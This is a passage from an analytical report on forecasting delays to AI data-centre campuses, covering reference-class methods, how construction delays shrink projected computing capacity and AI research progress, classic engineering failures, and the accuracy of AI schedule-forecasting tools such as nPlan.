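With weights of 70% for ordinary data centres, 20% for fossil-fuel plants and 10% for nuclear plants, the slip is 0.7 × 34 + 0.2 × 36 + 0.1 × 65 = 37.5%, and the 24-month campus opens in month 33. Someone who thinks the campus is much more like a reactor could use weights of 40%, 20% and 40%, which raise the slip to about 47% but delay the opening by only about two more months, to month 35.

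The weights matter more for the risk of an extreme delay. A weight of 40% on nuclear plants is best understood as a 40% chance that the campus's schedule will follow the pattern of reactor projects, some of which open very late. Combining only the averages loses this information about extreme delays, so it is better to combine the full distributions.

This method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the weights. Mariani and colleagues note that forecasting by similarity is open to biased selection and to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one considers. They propose grouping projects by algorithm, and applied this to 90 megaprojects at the start, halfway through and at completion, so that a project could move to a different group as it progressed. People with a stake in the forecast then no longer assign projects to groups themselves, but somebody still has to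 choose which features the algorithm compares. With 90 projects, some groups will also be too small to give a reliable distribution. Mariani and colleagues intend the method to support forecasts rather than produce them.

Another remedy is to pool different kinds of projects into a single class. Planners of fusion power plants do this because nobody has built a commercial one. Britain's STEP programme, which aims to build a prototype, commissioned a class of more than 250 projects from many sectors, worth over $600 billion in total. Brown, Lux and Cowan report in *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to Fusion power plant cost estimates* that the class provided median figures for cost and time overruns, but these are confidential. Woodruff and colleagues say such mixed classes draw on nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport projects. They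 question whether risks in one of these fields carry over to another, but see no other practical way to base the correction on evidence.

Brown and colleagues also used public data on comparable projects to check their work, which produced an uplift of 118%. They warn that the sample was far below the usual minimum of 20 to 30 projects. A larger problem may be their arithmetic, because elsewhere in the paper they twice report the final cost as a percentage of the estimate and call it the increase. They say the cost of Crossrail, a London railway, rose by 128% when it went from £14.8 billion to £18.9 billion, an increase of 28%. They give 260% for the high-speed railway HS2, which went from £48 billion to £125 billion, an increase of 160%. If the 118% contains the same error, the average increase in their sample was 18%.

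Pooling project types implicitly gives the most weight to those with the most data. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's energy data include 191 nuclear plants and 39 solar farms. Pooling them gives an average slip of about 54%, and a forecast of 37 months for the campus. Weighting the two types equally gives 32.5%, or 32 months. The forecasts differ by five months only because the researchers happened to find more records of nuclear plants than of solar farms.

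The case for a broad mixed class is weaker for AI campuses than for fusion plants, because companies have already built thousands of data centres and many gas plants and substations, while fusion planners have no past plants to study. In one study that Mariani and colleagues review, reference class forecasting did worse than every other method tested when the class wasn't specific enough.

### Forecasting each part of the campus

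A forecaster can also divide the campus into parts and predict each one from its own class of past projects. A hypothetical version of the 24-month plan allows 20 months to build the halls, a gas plant and a grid line at the same time, and four months to test them together. The forecaster predicts the testing time from RAND's process plants, whose start-up took twice as long as planned on average.

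| Part | Planned time | Reference class | Average slip | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halls and cooling | 20 months | Ordinary data centres | 34% | 27 months |
| Gas plant | 20 months | Fossil-fuel power plants | 36% | 27 months |
| Grid line | 20 months | Transmission lines | 8% | 22 months |
| Final testing | 4 months | Start-up of process plants | 100% | 8 months |

Testing can't begin until the slowest part is ready in month 27, so the campus opens in month 35. This is three months later than the forecast from ordinary data centres, entirely because of the tests. If the tests overran by only 34%, the campus would open in month 33. The forecaster therefore still faces the reference class problem on a smaller scale, having to choose a class for every part.

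This method is also too optimistic when several parts have to be ready together, because it uses the average time for each part. Suppose the halls and the gas plant are each equally likely to take 20 or 34 months, independently of each other. Each takes 27 months on average. But there is only a one in four chance that both are ready in month 20, and otherwise the campus has to wait until month 34. The average wait is therefore 30.5 months (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 34). With eight months of testing, the campus opens after 38.5 months on average instead of 35. That is close to the forecast based on nuclear plants, although no part of this campus is nuclear.

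The grid line has a similar problem. Only 12% of the transmission lines were late, but the average slip across all of them was 8%. If the others finished exactly on time, the late ones must have slipped by about 67% on average. The campus's line will probably be ready in month 20, but if it is late, it might take until month 33 and delay the opening to month 41. These figures count from the decision to build the line, so they exclude any time the campus has already spent in the connection queue.

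Other errors could make this forecast overstate delays. Ansar's 34% probably includes time that ordinary data centres spent waiting for power or finishing their tests, so the forecast may count some delays twice. A campus that can open on either the gas plant or the grid needs only one of them to be ready, so a late transmission line need not delay its opening.

Dividing a project into parts can also lead a forecaster back to the inside view. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe a 10-kilometre tunnel at Niagara whose planners analysed its risks in detail. The planners added 36 weeks to the schedule for the tunnelling contract, a margin that was supposed to give 90% certainty. The tunnel opened 42 months late. A forecast based on past results for each part is less exposed to planners' optimism, but it can still miss a part that nobody listed or a fault in how the parts work together.

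The record of ordinary data centres is the best starting point for a campus with an approved 24-month plan and a secure power supply, and it gives a forecast of 32 months. On-site generation, new cooling equipment and combined testing are reasons to add several months. The solar record would suit a developer repeating a finished design on a site that already has power. The nuclear record fits only a campus that depends on a new reactor, although a campus with several critical parts can be just as late for other reasons. If the developer has no confirmed date for power, none of these percentages can replace the utility's estimate of when it will connect the site.

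*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when a forecaster makes many predictions together, although they can't solve it for an individual case. With records of a hundred campuses, for example, a forecaster could check whether those with gas turbines or new developers opened later than predicted, and adjust the next forecasts. The records would be less informative if most of the campuses were waiting for transformers from the same few factories, because one shortage could delay them all.

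## What delays do to forecasts of AI computing capacity

The record of ordinary data centres suggests that a campus planned to open in month 24 would open in month 32. If the whole industry were eight months late, computing power at any given date would fall far short of the plan, because planned capacity is growing so fast.

Suppose that planned capacity doubles every T months and that every site opens d months late. The capacity in operation is then always what the plan called for d months earlier, so

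actual capacity = 2^(−d/T) × planned capacity

For example, with Epoch AI's doubling time of ten months for the largest single site (T = 10), an eight-month delay (d = 8) leaves actual capacity at 2^(−0.8), or 57%, of the plan.

The right value of T depends on what the forecast measures. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Electrical power grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and use by AI data centres to triple.

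| If the plan grows as fast as | Doubling time | Share of plan if 8 months late | Share of plan if 16 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing capacity | 7 months | 45% | 21% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 54% | 29% |
| Power at the largest single site | 10 months | 57% | 33% |
| Electricity use of AI data centres (forecast) | 38 months | 86% | 75% |
| Electricity use of all data centres (forecast) | 62 months | 91% | 84% |

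A forecaster who ignored an eight-month delay would overestimate total electricity use by about a tenth but predict more than twice the true amount of computing power.

A constant delay lowers capacity but does not change its growth rate. In the ten-month example, actual capacity also doubles every ten months and stays at 57% of planned capacity. Forecasters who extend the trend in operating capacity therefore already allow for delay, provided future sites are as late as past ones. Only forecasts based on promised opening dates need the correction.

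Growth slows if delays get longer. If the delay at newly opened sites rises by k months a year, builders complete only 12 − k months' worth of the plan each calendar year, which multiplies the growth rate by 1 − k/12. With k = 3, the doubling time rises from 10 months to just over 13. A delay that began at eight months would reach 17 months after three years, and capacity would then be 31% of the planned level. Even if builders performed as well as before, delays could lengthen as companies moved to campuses that take longer to build. A 34% slip is eight months on a 24-month plan but 12 months on a 36-month plan.

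The formula assumes that every site is equally late. If half the planned capacity opens on time and half opens 16 months late, the average delay is still eight months, but actual capacity is 66% of the plan instead of 57%. Forecasters therefore need to know how delays vary across sites as well as their average. Cancellations lower the total further. If developers abandoned a third of planned capacity and opened the rest eight months late, they would deliver 38% of the plan.

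### When every part has to be ready

A site can start work only when its last essential part is ready. If it needs a finished hall, a power supply, cooling and chips, and each independently has an 80% chance of being ready on time, the site has a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of starting on time. To raise that to 80%, each part would need about a 95% chance.

Delays to the parts of a single site are rarely independent, since bad weather or a disorganised contractor can delay several of them. If each part still has an 80% chance of being on time, the site's chance of opening on time is therefore higher than 41%. In the extreme case, where the parts are either all on time or all late, the site's chance is 80%.

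The same rule applies to the industry as a whole. If developers plan to finish buildings and power for 12 GW in a year but chipmakers deliver processors for only 10 GW, a delay to 2 GW of the buildings does not reduce computing capacity that year. Forecasters who subtract both the late buildings and the missing chips would count some of the shortfall twice.

A calculator from a Stanford course assumes that computing supply grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. Its default values are 45% a year for chip production and 15% for energy, so it gives growth of 15% a year at most. Emberson's figure, by contrast, is 3.3-fold a year, or 230% growth. The calculator's rule is easy to misuse because a slow-growing input limits the total only when no spare supply is left. Until then, AI companies can take power that others would have used and get more computing from each watt.

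### Shortages that delay many sites at once

Forecasts of a total are usually more reliable than forecasts of its parts, because early sites offset late ones. This works less well when the same shortages delay many sites. If the delay at each of n sites has a standard deviation of σ, and the delays at any two sites have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average delay is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

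If the delay at each of 100 sites has a standard deviation of 10 months, the standard deviation of the average delay is one month if the delays are independent and 5.5 months if the correlation between any two sites' delays is 0.3. With 1,000 sites, the first figure falls to about ten days, while the second stays at about 5.5 months.

AI campuses share many suppliers. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) identifies bottlenecks for data centres in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that all three big memory makers had already sold most of their supply for 2026. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022, had risen by around 30% since November because customers could not get newer chips. Skilled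 labour can also be a bottleneck, since electricians who are still finishing one campus can't start on the next.

During a shortage, one developer's success can cause another's delay. If factories can make transformers for only 50 of the 60 sites that need them this year, ten sites will be late no matter who orders first. The finding that developers who ordered early opened on time therefore doesn't show that every developer could have. Early orders increase the total number of sites that open on time only if they lead manufacturers to expand production.

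### What published forecasts assume about delay

Epoch AI projects the computing power of individual sites to 2028, measured in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. In June 2026, it projected that the record for a single site would rise from 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 2 million at Goodnight in October 2027, 3.5 million at a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027, and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028.

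The projections have no general allowance for delay. In its data on build times, Epoch AI defines each milestone as the earliest date when it expects a site to have reached a threshold. However, its researchers do not simply copy companies' promises. Oracle planned 1.4 GW at Shackelford County for the second half of 2026, while Epoch AI expected the site to have only the equivalent of 310,000 H100s at the start of 2027, less than a third of what it expected from the 1.2 GW campus at Abilene.

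If every future site in these projections opened eight months late, the record in January 2028 would still be 1.1 million, 30% of the projected figure. The formula gives 45% for a seven-month doubling time, but the shortfall is larger here because the record depends on a few very large sites, three of which are due within about three months of each other. A forecast of the largest site is therefore more sensitive to delay than a forecast of the total.

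Staff at the US Federal Reserve built a forecast of spending from project plans. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, used construction records from 2003 to September 2025, when developers had more than $1 trillion of data centres in planning. They estimated that developers abandon 33% of planned projects and take about 11 months to go from plan to construction. For construction itself they fitted

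months to build = 19.15 + 2.15 × log V

where V is the project's cost in billions of dollars and the logarithm is natural. A $1 billion project takes about 19 months. They assumed that owners spend the money evenly over the construction period, then ran 1,000 simulations in which each project survived or was abandoned at random.

Across the simulations, investment reached an average annual rate of $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with 90% of the simulations between about $240 billion and $450 billion. By the end of 2027, the rate was $360 billion if new plans arrived at a quarter of their recent pace and $930 billion if they arrived at twice that pace.

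Brandsaas and colleagues based their forecast on how long past projects actually took, so it already includes ordinary delays. Their main forecast does not include delays from new shortages, though they mention strain on land, labour, equipment, power and capital, and say that longer build times would push spending back roughly in proportion.

The simulations' range is also too narrow to cover a shared delay. Individual projects' times from plan to construction had a standard deviation of 15 months, but the simulations varied only the average, by about half a month, and treated each project's abandonment as independent of the others. Almost none of them would include a delay as large as a transformer shortage that held up every site for six months. The build-time equation is also uncertain for the largest campuses. It gives 27 months for a gigawatt campus at Epoch AI's typical cost of $38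 billion, but the data included only 48 completed projects above $250 million, and most plans in that group were for less than $500 million.

The IEA's forecast explicitly allows for delay. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the agency's November outlook counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, and treats power grids as a tighter limit than chips. Earlier in the year, although AI use had surged, the IEA had kept its central forecast close to its 2025 one because it expected bottlenecks to hold back construction. Its forecast implies average growth of about 14% a year to 2030, compared with almost 20% in 2025. Lowering this forecast further to account for delays would count the same bottlenecks twice.

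In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) use construction progress to defend SemiAnalysis's forecast that companies will add 43 GW in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner had called the forecast too aggressive and expected about 25 GW. They answer that 40 campuses in advanced construction, most of them more than half finished, will alone deliver over 24 GW that year.

This is good evidence that Gerstner's figure is too low, since hundreds of other sites are also well advanced, but it is weaker evidence for 43 GW. If the 24 GW is due evenly through 2027 and each site slips by four months, a third of it, or 8 GW, will open in 2028. Some capacity due in 2026 will slip into 2027 and make up part of the loss. The sites also have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place, which may limit delays, but at Nebius's New Jersey campus the slow work began after the walls and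 roof were up.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Few of these forecasts are old enough to check. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. By June, its projection for the site was 1.1 million, about a fifth less. Delay may be the reason, but SpaceX could also have chosen different chips or changed the size of the project.

An Epoch AI estimate provides a rough check on the Federal Reserve forecast. Epoch AI reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7% of American GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. With GDP at around $31 trillion, the increase is worth about $220 billion a year. Brandsaas and colleagues had forecast $180 billion for the quarter before and $370 billion for the quarter after, so spending seems to have been roughly on course. However, the two measures differ, and neither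 adjusts for inflation. If memory and transformers cost more than expected, spending can match a forecast while less capacity opens.

Forecasts of demand have changed more than any plausible delay would change them. James (2026) reports in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* that the research firm BNEF raised its forecast of American data-centre demand in 2035 from 106 GW to 194 GW in seven months. The 106 GW forecast was already 36% higher than the one from April 2025. An analyst who had cut an earlier forecast to allow for late construction would have moved further from the latest one. These figures are all forecasts, and BNEF could still revise the latest one down.

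### How much late computers would slow AI

If AI improved only because companies used more computing power, an eight-month delay in capacity would delay AI progress by about eight months. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives reasons to expect a smaller effect. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an Anthropic employee clarified that this count includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

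A training run of 10²⁶ operations does not need a gigawatt campus. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, the run takes 2.9 million chip-days, which is three days on a million chips or 29 days on 100,000, the number Colossus had in 2024.

Other forecasters expected training runs to grow much larger. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* describes a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, that training one leading model could require more than 4 GW by 2030. Delays to campuses would matter far more if that forecast proved right. Some of the largest Claude models may already have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models.

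Data from OpenAI also suggest that progress can speed up without a matching jump in construction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined how well 13 of OpenAI's models, before their later training, predicted text from the company's own code. Their error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Growth in the world's computing capacity did not speed up that much. OpenAI may have found better algorithms or devoted a larger share of its computers to each model. Either would let progress continue for a while when new sites are late.

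However, researchers need computers to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute falls to 57% of the plan and labour doesn't change, progress runs at 0.57^0.45, or 78%, of the planned rate. If labour and planned compute both double every ten months, software progress would reach each planned rate 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 months late. If labour did not grow, compute would be the only source of acceleration and the delay would be the full eight months.

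The effect grows as AI systems do more of the research, because those systems run on the same computers as the experiments. If AI did all the work and its labour also fell to 57% of the plan, the exponents would add up to 1, so progress would run at 57% of the planned rate. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic's growing research compute explains much of the company's recent acceleration. The evaluator METR had attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. If Tadepalli is right, late data centres would slow research more than METR's estimate implies.

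Some algorithms also bring large gains only when companies train larger models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, invents an example in which a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Delays in getting computers would postpone such gains. Davidson thinks these gains make up little of the algorithmic progress that companies measure, because they probably measure it every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

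The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will take over AI research, has estimated the effect of a much larger cut. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration as AI improves itself, by a year. In their example, a company starts at 64%, so the cap removes about three-quarters of its research compute. A 15-month construction delay would remove about the same share if planned capacity doubled every seven months. By this estimate, a construction delay of that length would delay the intelligence explosion by somewhat less, about a year.

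A company whose data centres are late could also protect its research by serving fewer customers or renting computers from others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI had planned to use 12% of the world's computing power, but only 57% of the planned total was built, it would need 21% of what was built to keep to its plan. All five developers would find this harder to do at once. If they had planned to use half of the total, they would need 87% of what was built, and would have to outbid nearly every other user.

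## Kinds of unforeseen failure and what AI planning tools can find

An eight-month delay could leave AI companies with about half the computing power they had planned for, so a tool that found the causes of delays in advance would be valuable. AI planning should help most with problems that people missed because they had too little time to read or calculate, and least with problems that nobody yet had the information to foresee.

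### What counts as an unknown unknown

Planners usually call a problem an unknown unknown if it was on nobody's list of risks. Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, give a stricter definition that also asks whether the missing item matters. In simplified form, they describe a project by its payoff Π(ω, A). Here ω is the state of the world, including the soil, the regulations and the behaviour of the equipment, and A is the plan the team carries out. No team can distinguish every possible state, so it groups them into events such as "wet ground" and "dry ground". These groups are good enough if any two states ω₁ and ω₂ in the same group give the same payoff under every plan:

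Π(ω₁, A) = Π(ω₂, A)

An unknown unknown is a factor the team has overlooked that makes this equation false. Pich and colleagues describe a company preparing land for houses at Ladera Ranch in California. The company knew the soil might be wet and could plan for that, but it sometimes found prehistoric ruins or a rare species. Two wet sites look the same to a team that has never thought about ruins, but their payoffs are very different if one has ruins. Once the company has found ruins on one site, they become an ordinary risk on the next.

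Evidence can correct an underestimated risk more easily than one nobody has thought of. Suppose engineers give a pump fault a 1% chance, then see a test result that is 20 times as likely with the fault as without it. By Bayes' rule, they should raise the chance to about 17%. If they have never thought of the fault, they have in effect given it a probability of zero, and no test result can raise it, because 20 times zero is zero. They first have to notice that none of their explanations fits the result.

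The two mistakes are hard to separate in practice. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) measures them together by comparing the total risk of catastrophic failure with the risk from causes engineers already understood.

| System | Total early risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | About 10 |
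| Space Shuttle, before its 25th flight | About 5 |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 |
| Delta rocket | About 1 |
| Commercial nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |

The ratio for reactors is based on only three core meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years, compared with a prediction of one per 20,000 reactor-years. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more meltdowns would have been about 4%. The predicted rate was therefore probably too low, but three meltdowns are too few to show exactly by how much.

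Benjamin and colleagues attribute both Shuttle disasters to underappreciated risks. NASA had seen damaged seals and falling foam on earlier flights and judged them acceptable. Delta had almost no hidden risk because its designers started from the Thor rocket, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced its unreliable parts. These figures are about accidents, and delays may follow a different pattern, but the Delta example shows that designers can learn a lot from a predecessor's record.

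### Surprises that somebody could have foreseen

Many unknown unknowns were unknown only to the people in charge. Ramasesh and Browning (2014), in *A conceptual framework for tackling knowable unknown unknowns in project management*, argue that managers can find such problems by looking for the conditions that hide them. Browning, in *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects*, lists six of these conditions:

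- complexity, meaning many parts that affect each other
- complicatedness, meaning that the people involved find the project hard to understand
- rapid change
- vague information
- habits of thought that make people ignore warnings
- a culture that punishes bad news

Managers can look for each of the six conditions in six places: the product, the work, the organisation, the tools, the goals and the surroundings. Browning suggests eleven ways to check the resulting 36 combinations, including independent reviews, long interviews, checklists from past projects and data mining. AI could help with several of these, but it can't make engineers report faults when they are afraid to.

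Browning's main evidence is that investigators of disasters and overruns often find that somebody on the project already knew the crucial fact. Kim (2012), in *Characterizing unknown unknowns*, also concludes that many unidentified risks could have been identified. A reader objected that people easily mistake what happened for what they could have predicted. Browning agreed that this is a danger but answered that in many cases people did know the fact at the time.

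That reply shows that the information existed, but not that a manager could have picked it out. On a project with thousands of workers, somebody has probably worried about almost everything that could go wrong. To measure how many surprises were knowable, researchers would also have to count the warnings about problems that never happened.

### When to plan, learn or try several things at once

Pich and colleagues match three strategies to what a team knows. If the team knows all the events that matter and can work out their effects, it can plan in advance, with reserves and instructions for each event. Their example is a cruise ship under construction in France, where the main difficulty was coordinating hundreds of subcontractors. If the team may not know all the important factors, it should plan only the next steps in detail, watch for results that don't fit, and be ready to replan. If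 the effects are too complex to predict, or learning is too slow, it can try several solutions and keep the best, as NASA did with its lunar module in the 1960s.

Trying several options at once makes more sense when time is short and each option is cheap. If each of three power suppliers has a 60% chance of delivering on time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. The benefit shrinks if all three are waiting for transformers from the same factory. An AI campus uses this strategy when it arranges both gas turbines and a grid connection. Project Jupiter in New Mexico instead pursued turbines first and switched to fuel cells after meeting opposition.

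Pich and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise rules for choosing between the strategies and that others still need to test the theory. It is useful here mainly for showing what AI planning can and can't replace. More computing power makes it easier to prepare for known events and work out complicated effects, but it doesn't by itself identify events missing from the plan.

### What would have revealed the failure

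To judge what AI could have found, it helps to sort failures by the information that would have revealed them.

| What would have revealed it | Example |
|---|---|
| Records of other projects | Transformers take two to three years to arrive |
| Calculation from known physics or from the plan itself | The gas plants planned for Project Jupiter could emit more than their permits would allow |
| A physical test | Screws came loose from the James Webb telescope's sunshield covers in a noise test |
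| Nothing at the time, because it depended on other people's later decisions | China added safety requirements at Sanmen after the Fukushima accident |

AI planning tools rely mainly on records and calculation. Three famous engineering failures show how hard it can be to assign a failure to one row.

**The Tacoma Narrows Bridge**, a suspension bridge in the state of Washington, collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened. Its designers had made it strong enough to resist the steady push of the wind, but its narrow, shallow deck began to twist in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. A simplified equation for the twist x is

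mx″ + (c − aU)x′ + kx = 0

where m, c and k are the deck's inertia, damping and stiffness, U is the wind speed, and a measures how strongly the wind feeds the motion. Damping normally makes each swing smaller than the last. Once aU is greater than c, each swing is larger, so a steady wind can destroy the bridge.

The designers could have learned of the danger from records, because wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. Aircraft engineers already used similar equations for wings, but nobody could reliably do the calculation for a bridge deck of that shape, so measuring the danger required a physical test. The deck had moved alarmingly even during construction, so the state hired an engineer to test models in a wind tunnel. He recommended changes to the deck only days before the bridge fell.

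**The Comet**, made by the British company de Havilland, was the first jet airliner. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, after about 1,290 and 900 flights. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, because cracks had grown from the corner of a window.

De Havilland had run a similar test, in which a section of cabin lasted for more than 15,000 cycles. But engineers had already tested that section's strength at about twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal around the windows and made it more resistant to cracks than the metal in the airliners. Physical testing therefore revealed the failure only when engineers used a representative aircraft. Engineers had known about metal fatigue for a century, so the cracks were a known risk to which they had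 assigned too low a probability. The unknown unknown was the strength test's effect on the later fatigue test.

**London's Millennium Bridge**, a footbridge across the Thames, swayed sideways under the crowds on its opening day in June 2000 and closed two days later. Walkers always push slightly from side to side. On a moving deck they adjust their steps, and their push grows with the deck's sideways speed. Arup, the bridge's engineers, tested people on the bridge and found that each walker added a force of about 300 newtons for every metre per second of movement. For a crowd spread evenly along a span, the sway starts to grow at

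N = 8πζfM/k

walkers, where ζ is the damping ratio, f is the frequency of the sway, M is the mass that moves, and k is the 300 newton-seconds per metre that Arup measured. In an invented example, a span with a moving mass of 100 tonnes, a frequency of one sway per second and a damping ratio of 0.5% can carry only about 42 people before the sway grows. Doubling the damping doubles the number. Arup added dampers, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

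The formula is simple, but using it required first measuring k with people walking on a moving surface. Engineers could have learned of the danger from existing records alone, because Japanese researchers had described the same effect on a crowded footbridge in 1993. British design rules covered the up-and-down forces of walking but not this sideways effect. Of the three cases, this is the one where an AI search of the technical literature could most plausibly have helped.

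The category a failure falls into also depends on how broadly one describes it. Records showed that wind could destroy suspension bridges, but not that the Tacoma Narrows deck would twist in a 42-mile-an-hour wind. If a tool gave only the general warning, the designers would still need a reason to investigate it rather than the hundreds of other warnings in the literature.

### How an AI schedule forecast works

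Planners of most large projects already use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate finishing dates, based on experts' ranges for how long each activity will take. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* gives a house-building example in which the ordinary schedule ends on 10 February, but the expected date from the simulation is 25 February.

The London company nPlan replaces the experts' ranges with ones learned from past schedules. Phillips, Amratia and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Implementation of AI-based risk management processes on construction megaprojects*, and nPlan's own description of the product explain the steps:

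1. A planner uploads the schedule, including every activity, its planned duration and the activities it depends on.
2. A graph neural network, a model that learns from both the activities and the links between them, examines each one. nPlan says it uses more than 160 features, such as spare time and working calendars.
3. The model gives the probability of each possible duration.
4. A simulation picks a duration for every activity, finds the finishing date and repeats this many times.
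5. The user can force some activities to finish on time and run the simulation again, to see how much earlier the project would end.

The next table is an invented example. Crews install transformers and cooling at the same time, then test the whole system. All times are in weeks.

| Run | Transformers | Cooling | Testing | Finish | Finish if transformers are on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 10 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
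| 1 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 27 | 21 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 26 | 26 |

Keeping the transformers on time moves the average finish across the three runs two weeks earlier. The software can calculate this benefit without any information about how to get the transformers delivered sooner. In run 3, testing takes 14 weeks because it sometimes took that long in past projects. Like a reference class, the model can allow for such a delay without identifying the fault that will cause it, but this doesn't help the crew find the fault. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't show why past activities were late. A separate AI model suggests possible causes.

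*Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) proposes revising estimated durations as results arrive from the site. This could suit a campus with eight similar halls. Suppose a planner expects each hall to take 10 weeks and gives that estimate the same weight as one completed hall. If the first three halls take 14 weeks each, the new estimate for each remaining hall is (10 + 3 × 14)/4 = 13 weeks.

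### How accurate the forecasts are

The most detailed figures come from nPlan's own *Model Performance 101* (2023). The company trained its model on 70% of its projects, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this with different random splits. It compared the model with two standard simulations, PERT and log-normal, which applied a fixed type of distribution to every activity. CRPS is a score that compares the whole range of a forecast with the result, and a lower score is better.

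| Method | Average error per activity | CRPS per activity | Median forecast of project length, as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | 1,514 working hours | 704 | 204% |
| Log-normal | 237 working hours | 105 | 163% |
| nPlan | 106 working hours | 64 | 114% |

The model clearly beat both alternatives, but they were weak baselines. The PERT simulation predicted durations twice as long as the actual ones, whereas human planners usually underestimate durations, so it doesn't represent what an experienced risk team would have forecast. Phillips and colleagues, who all worked for nPlan, say that the model is at least twice as accurate as any version of the traditional method. That holds for average error, but the model's CRPS was only 39% lower than the log-normal simulation's. They also say that parametric estimating, which uses equations like RAND's, has outperformed the traditional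 method, so comparing the model with such an equation would be more informative.

Splitting the projects at random may also have made the test too easy. Phillips and colleagues report that the pandemic raised the median delay from 80 to 214 days. With a random split, the model could learn from projects delayed by the pandemic and then be tested on projects that began before it. A fairer test would train the model only on projects that finished before the test projects started.

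nPlan says the model identified 47.9% of the projects that ran more than 30% late, using only their original schedules. It counted a delay as identified if the model gave it a probability above 30%. The company did not report how often the model gave false alarms. Suppose 1,500 of 14,000 projects are that late and the model flags 48% of them, or 720. If it also flags 10% of the other 12,500, it produces 1,250 false alarms, and only 37% of its warnings are correct.

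nPlan's *AI FOR CAPITAL PROJECT DELIVERY* gives newer figures that account for false alarms. It reports that the model predicted more than 85% of delays longer than a month, and that nine in ten of the delays it predicted happened. These figures count activities rather than projects, so if one late transformer delayed a hundred later activities, the model could be credited with a hundred correct predictions. Forecasts also get easier as a project progresses, and nPlan doesn't say how far ahead it made these. The figures are therefore not comparable with the 2023 test.

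nPlan's figure for the number of projects in its dataset may actually count schedules. *Build the infrastructure AI runs on. With AI* refers to 750,000 past projects, while the company's main product page gives more than 780,000 past project *schedules*. A project can produce many schedules as planners update them. In 2023 the company had 539,569 schedules, but its test set contained 14,184 projects. If that was 30% of the total, there were about 47,000 projects, or one for every 11 schedules, which is still several times the size of Flyvbjerg's dataset.

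Other researchers work with much less data. *Predictive Framework for Dominant Delay Risks in Metallurgical Projects* describes a model based on 20 completed projects and 39 delay events. Its first results matched how long projects actually took, but 20 projects are too few to learn much about rare delays.

### Alternative schedules, design clashes and documents

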